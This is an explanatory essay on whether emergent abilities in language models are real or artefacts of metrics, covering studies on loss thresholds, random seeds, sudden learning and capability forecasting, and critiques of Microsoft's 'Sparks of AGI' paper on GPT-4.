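Dependence between token errors can greatly change how often a whole answer is correct. With a per-token accuracy of p = 0.9, a model gets 59% of five-token answers right if its errors are independent, but 90% if it always gets all five tokens right or all five wrong. Real arithmetic falls between these two cases, since a forgotten carry can spoil more than one digit. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors in longer texts are concentrated in a small number of key tokens. Accuracy would then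 depend mainly on how many key tokens an answer contains, and a long answer with few of them could be as likely to be correct as a short one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether error rates stay constant. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Even so, the best model in that experiment, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

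Part of the decline came from the length of the conversation and part from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected. The effect hardly changes an all-or-nothing score, because the first mistake already makes the model fail the task. It does raise the number of errors, which will grow faster than L(1 − p). The error count may therefore be less smooth on long tasks than it was supposed to be.

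Sinha and colleagues also used the p^L equation, but to show that improving single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can let a model complete tasks ten times as long. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete 69 steps in a row half of the time. At 99.9%, it can complete 693. Many jobs fail after one mistake, and for those the sharp rise in exact-match accuracy reflects a real change in what people can use the model for.

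### From metrics to predictions about AGI

In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They were more cautious in the conference version, writing that it is "possibly responsible for some" and adding that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others are due to the metric. Both versions state that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

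Stanford HAI's article, published on 8 May 2023, ten days after the preprint, went much further. It included the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and the claim that "we don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto" AGI. Schaeffer was partly responsible for the tone. Besides his remark about seeing AGI coming, he told the institute that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The article also reported that the team had examined 29 metrics, ten fewer than the paper gives.

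Others drew similar conclusions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the Stanford paper and expresses confidence that people would "see it coming from far away".

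The step from the paper to the prediction needs a premise that the paper does not supply:

1. For some tasks, researchers have found a metric on which past models improved smoothly.
2. For the abilities that matter most, researchers will have such a metric before the ability arrives, and will know what score on it corresponds to success.
3. Therefore people will see AGI, or a dangerous ability, coming.

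The Stanford experiments support only the first statement. The argument also needs the second, which is much harder to establish. The computer scientist Boaz Barak explained why in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), using the example of an athlete who jumps a little higher each week. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach that height, and a coach who measures them can tell when success is near. But the coach knows how high the hurdle is and knows to measure height. For many real tasks, Barak wrote, nobody knows how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. A company could therefore predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks the model would be able to do.

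CSET makes the same point using the fear that AI could help people plan biological attacks. The RAND Corporation had groups of researchers spend hundreds of hours writing plans for such attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without, and then scored the plans. The models did not seem to help at the time, and it is far from obvious which smooth metric would reveal the size at which a future model would start to help. CSET also notes that researchers found the smooth metrics for arithmetic only after they had seen the jumps, and that nobody can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure. AGI is particularly hard to forecast because researchers do not agree on what would count as achieving it.

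The charge of hindsight is only partly fair. Edit distance and the Brier score were well known long before 2022, and partial credit is an obvious idea. However, these metrics do not show which score should serve as a warning. An evaluator who saw a model's errors fall from 4.5 to 2.5 per answer would know it was improving, but would need the p^L equation, or something like it, to work out when it would become reliable.

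The paper is more useful as a guide to building early warnings than as evidence that they are unnecessary. For example, a safety test might have 20 hard tasks, each with five steps and graded only as pass or fail. A model's success rate per step could rise from 10% to 50% while its test score stayed at or near zero. The developer would report no dangerous ability and might then be surprised by the next model. Giving partial credit for each step, adding more questions and testing more model sizes would each make that surprise less likely.

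### Does only the right answer count?

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied to the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. His main example is a request to ChatGPT for the sum of 15 and 23. The user wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would be a poor measure of whether the model can add. Wei argued that exact match is often the metric people care about, so a jump on it matters even when another metric rises smoothly.

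Miranda's answer, as he told AIhub, is that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because teachers do not conclude from one mistake that a pupil cannot do mathematics. Miranda and Wei are each right about a different use of a test. Teachers want to know how far a pupil has come, and people forecasting the next model want to know the same about a model. A person who relies on a model to calculate a drug dose needs the right number. Wei's reply shows that the jump can matter in practice, but it does not rebut the claim that the jump was predictable.

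Wei's stronger argument concerns prediction. He accepted part of the criticism, writing that a smooth substitute metric would be "very significant" if it let researchers predict when a model would succeed on the metric that matters. They would have to measure several small models, forecast a larger model's loss, and then convert that loss into exact-match accuracy. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, but other behaviours remained unpredictable even from models trained with half of it.

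He also gave examples of emergence that a change of metric did not seem to remove. On a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink. On some other tasks, several metrics with partial credit all jumped at the same model size. But partial credit does not guarantee smoothness. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that BLEU, a common translation score, gives zero to a perfect three-word translation because it requires matching runs of four words. The kink in the loss is better evidence for Wei's side, since the Stanford team's equations rest on the assumption that loss is smooth.

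Wei also accepted that testing many more model sizes might turn a jump into a continuous curve, but he thought this would change little. If small models all score near zero, a researcher who extends that flat line will still fail to predict the rise. That is true if the researcher looks only at accuracy, but the Stanford team advised using a different metric, or enough questions to see that the line is not flat.

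Other researchers were similarly divided in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable". Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised the way the paper broke tasks into steps, but said that jumps also occurred on one-step tasks and continuous metrics. Koyejo stated his claim more modestly than the Stanford article had, saying that strong claims of emergence have "as much to do with the way we choose to ..." as with what the models are doing.

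By September 2024 Schaeffer was less certain. In the Imbue podcast interview *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he said that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether sudden changes came from the models or from the evaluations. He thought real emergent abilities might exist. His main lesson was that anyone predicting a model's abilities must consider how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have.

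That lesson has lasted better than the term "mirage". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability is emergent. Researchers have also made progress on the forecasting that Wei asked for. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) studied 25 collections of training data. Continuous scores made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable, using 0.01% of the target model's computation. However, these were existing benchmarks with known answers, which forecasters don't have for an ability that nobody yet knows how to test.

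## Whether sudden gains survive better measurement

People arguing over metrics conflated three questions: whether an ability appears suddenly as models get larger, whether it appears suddenly during the training of a single model, and whether anyone can forecast it. These questions can have different answers. A model might learn to copy text during a single hour of a month-long training run, on the day its developers had predicted. Another ability might improve gradually with model size and still surprise everyone because nobody had thought to test for it.

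Researchers have since run experiments on all three questions, mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones. Some of the results don't fit well with either side's position in the original dispute.

### A threshold in loss

Size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better. Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University therefore compared models by loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained 31 models of the same basic design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, processed up to 3 trillion tokens each. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters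 and processed at most 500 billion tokens.

The team tested the models on 12 benchmarks, including repeated tests of the three main models during training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss, but often scored differently when they had used the same amount of computing.

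Du and colleagues proposed a new definition on this evidence: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If the score measures improvement over chance, then

score = f(L) when L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the model's loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as loss falls. A scaling law converts the threshold into a model size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

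L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, and N₀ and α are constants. The ability then appears at N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

If the floor is 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α is 0.3, a model needs about 10 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2. With a better training method that cuts the part of the loss above the floor by a fifth at every size, it needs only 4.8 billion. The size at which models cross the same loss threshold can therefore vary with the training method, which may help explain why PaLM gained some abilities with fewer parameters than LaMDA or GPT-3.

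Scores stayed flat until 2.2 and then climbed gradually. The climb could not be forecast from the flat stretch, because a line drawn through it shows no improvement. To test whether the metric had caused the flat stretch, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the flat stretch remained. They reported no such check for the word problems, where a model must work through several steps and produce exactly the right number. Small errors that compound over a long answer could still explain the flat stretch there.

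The loss threshold of 2.2 is also specific to one training recipe, because loss per token depends on how a model splits words into tokens. If a model's total loss on a word is 2, its loss per token is 2 when the word is a single token but 1 when the word is split into two, even though the model predicts the word no better. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on the same public text and correcting for differences in vocabulary. They also warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

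In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He expected "further transformative capabilities" once loss reached roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI measures this loss on its own program code, so these values can't be compared with Du's 2.2. Davidmanheim (2026) raised the token problem in a reply, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit, though a correction could fix that. Not knowing which capabilities will appear is a harder problem, because a laboratory that knows a threshold is near still does not know which test to prepare.

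### Why a smooth score may not help

The Stanford team behind the mirage argument made jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear by switching to the Brier score, on which lower is better. Du and colleagues object that this score can fall a long way before a model does better than random guessing. The score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so a model can halve its score on a four-option test, from 1.5 to 0.75, just by spreading its probability evenly, as the earlier example showed.

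Only a score below 0.75 is therefore evidence of knowledge. In Du's own models, the Brier score fell before loss reached 2.2 but was still no better than guessing. The team then calculated the guessing baselines for the four BIG-Bench tasks in the Stanford paper and concluded that only the largest model beat them. If so, much of the smooth curve showed models becoming less confident in wrong answers. That calculation depends on a guess about how the Stanford researchers had scaled their scores. Losing false confidence is also a kind of improvement, but anyone who uses it to forecast right answers will be misled.

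Three of the Stanford researchers later found a deeper problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how a model's raw probabilities become a multiple-choice score. They began with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it among everything it could write. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options gives the correct option's share. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer.

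They measured how closely each stage followed the amount of computing used in training, across five model families and 12 benchmarks. ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, was typical. At the log-likelihood stage, scores on about 90% of the questions had a correlation with computing above 0.75. When the calculation included the wrong options, only about 40% did. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and using accuracy weakened it further.

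An invented example shows how this can happen. The first four columns give the probability each model assigns to each option, out of everything it could write.

| | Correct option | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Wrong option D | Correct option's share | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| Larger model | 10% | 13% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.63 | Wrong |

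The larger model gives the correct answer five times as much probability, as a smooth trend would predict. But it also gives option B much more, so the correct answer's share is unchanged, the Brier score is worse and the model now answers wrongly. To forecast this outcome, a researcher would have to predict all four columns. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. These swings do not reliably cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift between wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

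This weakens the most hopeful reading of the mirage argument, that forecasters only need to find a smooth metric. The smoothest metric on these tests ignores the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, which also determine whether it answers correctly, and metrics that include them are much harder to predict. The finding covers multiple-choice questions and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and some benchmark averages may still be predictable even if correlations on single questions are weak. Schaeffer and colleagues thought researchers might fit a separate trend to each wrong option, but left open whether such trends would hold for larger models.

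### Luck and the random seed

Training begins with random connection strengths and a random ordering of the data. A number called the seed fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually end with nearly the same average loss, so graphs of ability against scale tend to show one run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what such graphs would look like with hundreds of runs.

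Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums well and others failing. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. On a separate counting task with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sharp jump across model sizes and another produced a nearly straight line.

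If the chance of learning a skill were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes, the average over many runs would climb steadily. But a researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and another researcher might see the jump at a different size. Both would be right that their larger model had the skill and their smaller one did not, but they could not conclude that the skill requires the larger size.

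The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the sums by the loss on each answer's worst token, which changes continuously, so the metric did not create them. They also found a real threshold when they increased the models' depth. No runs succeeded with fewer than three layers, but some did at three, well before most runs succeeded. Past that threshold, the chance of success rose gradually.

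Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team altered existing ones for a more realistic test. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions in varying proportions, using 80 random resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions were 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model had no cluster near 0% at the 10% mixture.

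Guessing would score 25%, so the copies that scored near 0% had not learned to reply with one of the four options. Many of the successful copies had learned little more than that. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn the *format* of a test in an all-or-nothing way, and that the split also appears under a continuous metric, since the loss on MMLU answers formed clusters too. It is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, and resetting two layers is a poor imitation of training from scratch. Format may also explain part of the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but probably not all of it, because their models improved from the outset on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

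Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on a simpler language task, turning statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, so only the test sentences could show which one a model had learned. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The extra layers made the models apply a rule more consistently, including the models that had learned the shortcut.

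A single curve can mislead forecasters in either direction. A company that trains one very large model gets one draw from the distribution of possible outcomes, and each of its smaller test models is also a single draw. A sound forecast would give the probability that the ability appears and how well the model will perform if it does.

### Sudden learning within one run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead follows individual models through training. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the input was the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9.

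The probability of the right answer stayed very small for thousands of steps, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

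The team then looked for the cause inside the network. A language model of this kind contains many attention heads, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. When the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version saved just after the jump and put them into the version saved just before it, the earlier model gained most of the missing ability. This is much stronger evidence than a graph because it identifies what the earlier model lacked.

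Probability is a continuous metric, so the simplest version of the mirage argument does not apply. But probability is an exponential function of loss, so a steady fall in loss can still look steep on a graph of probability. To address this, the team trained small models on artificial puzzles with known solutions in a second set of experiments, and found that the loss itself stayed level for long periods and then dropped. One puzzle used rows of coloured cells that change according to the colours of their neighbours. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, learning began almost at once.

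Average loss can still fall smoothly if a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, because the many small drops look smooth when added together. Baherwani and colleagues take their results as support for this view, which fits Ganguli's comparison of single abilities with a day's weather.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak described a related effect. He and others had trained networks to determine whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of digits was odd or even. The error rate and the loss both dropped abruptly, but the networks' connections to the relevant digits had been strengthening gradually beforehand, progress that no test of behaviour could detect.

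Barak also argued that some sharp gains come from the task itself and would remain under any metric. Many reasoning tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of completing them rises sharply as each step becomes more reliable, just as exact-match accuracy does on long answers.

### Forecasting an ability before it arrives

If abrupt learning has gradual causes inside the network, monitoring those causes might make it predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. Earlier research had shown that an attention head that attends to the previous token forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and 15 more that could not learn induction because their training text contained no repetition or because they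 had only one layer.

Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The formation of the previous-token head predicted the order of the runs almost perfectly, a median of 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on loss ranked the runs just as well but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new models. Induction appeared within the rule's 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms on models that could not learn the skill.

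Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the head formed in all 10 models that could not learn induction, giving 10 false warnings. Combining the head with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed them. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, more than doubled the number of steps between the warning and induction, but the ratio of the two step counts was more stable. Induction arrived at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 would put induction near step 5,950.

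This test is more demanding than those most claims of early warning have faced, because it includes cases where the ability never arrives. But one person ran it on one graphics card, and it covered only one simple ability. Howe acknowledges that researchers know which component precedes induction, but not what precedes most of the abilities they worry about. Howe also notes that a company trains its largest model only once and has no comparable runs in which the ability was blocked.

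The same caution applies to nearly all the evidence on sudden learning. Baherwani and colleagues point out that their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Du's largest model, at 32 billion parameters, is still smaller than the GPT-3 of 2020. Experiments on small models can show that some sudden gains are not produced by the metric, and they can reveal mechanisms to look for in larger models, but they can't show how often a leading model gains a complex skill, such as planning a cyberattack, in a single step. In the Pythia experiments the larger models learned more reliably, so chance may matter little for skills that a large model learns easily. It may matter more for skills that a large model can barely learn, as it does for copying in a tiny model, but nobody has trained enough large models to find out.

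Forecasters who work with leading models mostly extend trends in scores rather than examine the models' internal components. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and checked them against past results. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the common factor behind scores on many benchmarks, and used that to predict the score. Another approach is to train a small model directly on the difficult task. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and others in which this made some abilities appear at smaller sizes than usual, which hints at what a larger model might do without special training. Both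 approaches require an existing test.

Trends over time can also break, even in pretraining loss, which everyone in the dispute had treated as predictable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, a drop that would previously have taken a year took about seven weeks. The graph plots loss against release date, so it cannot separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods.

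### When better methods matter more than scale

The original definition of an emergent ability compares smaller models with larger ones, which makes sense while size is the main difference between models. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that the growth of AI abilities in recent years had come mainly from progress in algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed the count includes post-training. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because developers need it to find better algorithms.

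Suppose a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 each took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and only the newer one can find security flaws in software. The ability is not emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because neither model is larger. If the newer model had used half as much computing, the smaller model would have an ability that the larger one lacked. The definition still works within one family of models with the same data and training methods, and most of the 2022 evidence came from such families. But it is of little use for describing progress from one year's products to the next, which is what people mean when they ask whether AI will suddenly become dangerous.

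The effects of scale and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new techniques barely help small models, or even harm them, but become more valuable as training scales up. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that tried it only on small models might discard it, or adopt it and underestimate its benefit at larger scales. An ability that arrived this way would depend on both the technique and the scale, which is another reason a forecast based on small models would miss it.

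Du's definition handles some of this better. If a new algorithm lowers loss on the same text, the model moves towards the threshold just as it would if the developer had made it larger. But this loss is measured before reinforcement learning, and some of the recent gains came afterwards. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points to an index of AI ability that began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. An ability that comes from reinforcement learning can appear with no change in pre-training loss, so neither a limit on training operations nor a limit on loss would catch it. Developers would have to test for it directly after each stage of training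 that might have produced it.

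## The "Sparks of AGI" paper and its critics

Most of the experiments on sudden abilities relied on benchmarks. In March 2023, 14 Microsoft researchers argued that benchmarks could no longer measure the newest models, and tested GPT-4 on tasks they made up themselves. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*, describes several months of trials before OpenAI released the model to the public. The team, led by Sébastien Bubeck, concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". No other major technology company had published such a claim.

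The first version of "Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which described a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. GPT-4 did not have all of these abilities. By the team's own account, it planned badly and forgot each conversation when a new one began.

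### Why the team avoided benchmarks

Bubeck gave his reasons in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview recorded that month. GPT-4 might have seen any published benchmark during training, and Microsoft's researchers did not know exactly what OpenAI had trained it on. BIG-Bench's files contained a hidden identifying code to guard against this, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. The existing tests were also too easy for GPT-4. Most benchmarks need questions with one right answer, but Bubeck wanted to see how the model held a conversation, used a search engine or wrote something original. A benchmark that scores a film review by its similarity to a human-written one may give a low score to a review that is better than the human's.

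These are good reasons to distrust a high benchmark score, but they do not make improvised tasks any more reliable. The team acknowledged in the paper's introduction that their approach was subjective and informal, and might not satisfy the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. They were more confident elsewhere. The Register (2023) quoted their statement that GPT-4's skills "clearly demonstrate" that it can manipulate complex concepts, which they called a core aspect of reasoning.

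### A unicorn, nine eggs and an Olympiad problem

In the best-known demonstration, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that builds diagrams for mathematical papers out of shapes at stated positions. The result was crude but had the right parts, including a horn and a tail. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, so he took the drawing as a sign that the model had a concept of a unicorn and was not copying.

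To test this, the team deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. To place the horn correctly, the model had to work out from a set of coordinates which shape was the head. This is fair evidence against simple copying, although a model that had memorised a similar drawing might also manage it. It is much weaker evidence for Bubeck's conclusion that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn", because the test checks only whether the model can use the parts of the drawing correctly.

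In May 2023 the New York Times described another task in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows, then placing the laptop on top to make a flat platform for the bottle. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, GPT-4 then advised standing the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

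The arrangement is sensible, but one of GPT-4's reasons for it is wrong. It wrote that the nail's "sharp tip will prevent it from rolling or sliding off the bottle", but the tip was pointing up. The flat head keeps the nail in place. A reader who grades only the arrangement will give the answer full credit, though the mistake in the explanation may make others wonder how much physics the model had grasped.

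The paper also reported that GPT-4 could solve a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, called this "extremely misleading", because the Microsoft team had used a much simplified version of a problem from 2022. They gave GPT-4 the original. It asks for every function f that takes positive numbers to positive numbers, such that for each x exactly one y satisfies

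x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2

GPT-4 gave the right answer, f(x) = 1/x, but that is easy to guess, and its proof was wrong. The reason it gave for the two sides being equal was that otherwise one could increase y slightly without breaking the inequality. This works only if f has no jumps, which the problem does not guarantee. The proof then relied on an unproven equation to conclude that the one y that goes with each x must be x itself.

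That last claim is true and has a short proof. Suppose the partner of x is a different number y. Then x is not its own partner, so 2x·f(x) > 2 and f(x) > 1/x. The condition is symmetric in x and y, so f(y) > 1/y as well. Therefore x·f(y) + y·f(x) is greater than x/y + y/x, which is never less than 2, so x and y cannot be partners. GPT-4 stated the key fact but did not prove it, and an Olympiad tests the proof. Its failure on the harder problem shows that "Olympiad level" was too generous, but not that its solution to the simpler problem was wrong.

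GPT-4 did better at programming. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that it passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and that on the Amazon questions it beat every human user of the website that hosted them. He warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, so the interviews don't test for it.

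### The failures the paper reported

One section of the paper covers the limits of a model that produces its answer one word at a time. Bubeck's favourite example gives the model a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks it to change a single digit to reach a different total. If the target is 595, the only solution is to change the 3 to a 4. A person tries one digit after another before answering. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, then justified the mistake because its guess had become part of the text from which it predicted the next words. Sinha and colleagues later measured a similar effect when they planted errors in a model's earlier answers.

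The model also failed at simple addition and invented facts. It gave the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport as gate C2 instead of B3. Ece Kamar, a co-author, told the New York Times that GPT-4's behaviours "are not always consistent". Bubeck thought its intelligence was real but very unlike a person's, because it could solve Olympiad-level problems yet make elementary-school mistakes.

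These admissions are to the team's credit and make it harder to dismiss the paper as pure promotion, but they also complicate its main claim. If a person solves an Olympiad problem, one can safely assume that they can add. That kind of assumption was not safe with GPT-4, so success on one task was weak evidence of how the model would do on the next, and calling it "general" depends on that inference.

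### Whether outsiders could check the claim

The Microsoft team had tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Outside experts could not use this version, so they could not verify the paper's claims, as the New York Times pointed out. Microsoft replied that the public version was less powerful, which may well be true but makes the claims even harder to check. If an outsider repeats an experiment on the public model and gets a poor result, as Ma and colleagues did with the Olympiad problem, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the paper's claims were exaggerated or the model had changed.

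Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, focused on OpenAI's secrecy in an essay he published the day after the paper appeared. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's design or training data. Without the data, he argued, scientists could not tell whether the model had reasoned its way to an answer or had seen something similar in training. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to its training data, so even a newly invented question might not stay new for long. Bubeck shared the worry about what GPT-4 had seen, and he responded by changing tasks so that no stored text would cover them, as with the deleted horn. This helps only with the tasks the team altered.

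The choice of examples in "Sparks of AGI" raises a different doubt, because a claim about general ability needs a success rate, and a collection of striking examples can't supply one. Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of puzzle 30% of the time. A researcher who tries ten such puzzles has a 97% chance of at least one success and is almost certain to see some failures too, so the same ten attempts could provide examples for an enthusiastic paper or a sceptical one. "Sparks of AGI" does include failures, however, and one good drawing of a unicorn is enough to prove that a model can draw one.

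Emily Bender said the paper lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown that its tests measured what they were supposed to measure. She made the objection in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the podcast she presents with the sociologist Alex Hanna. A bar examination is meant to check whether a person has the knowledge a lawyer needs. Whether or not it does that for people, no one had shown that a language model's score on it corresponds to anything of value. Bubeck had made a similar point about job interviews, but he thought that creative questions and long conversations would reveal intelligence, which "we recognize … when we see it". Bender thought it was a mistake to judge intelligence by eye.

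The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the New York Times that people, including those who work in the field, attribute human qualities to any complicated machine, which supports Bender on that point. Informal tests do little to guard against this habit, because the person impressed by the system also grades its answers.

### A company's interest and a vague word

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Bubeck announced the paper on Twitter, where he explained that his team had early access to GPT-4 for its work on Bing. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". Bubeck and Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, said they had been unsure how to describe the model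 and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

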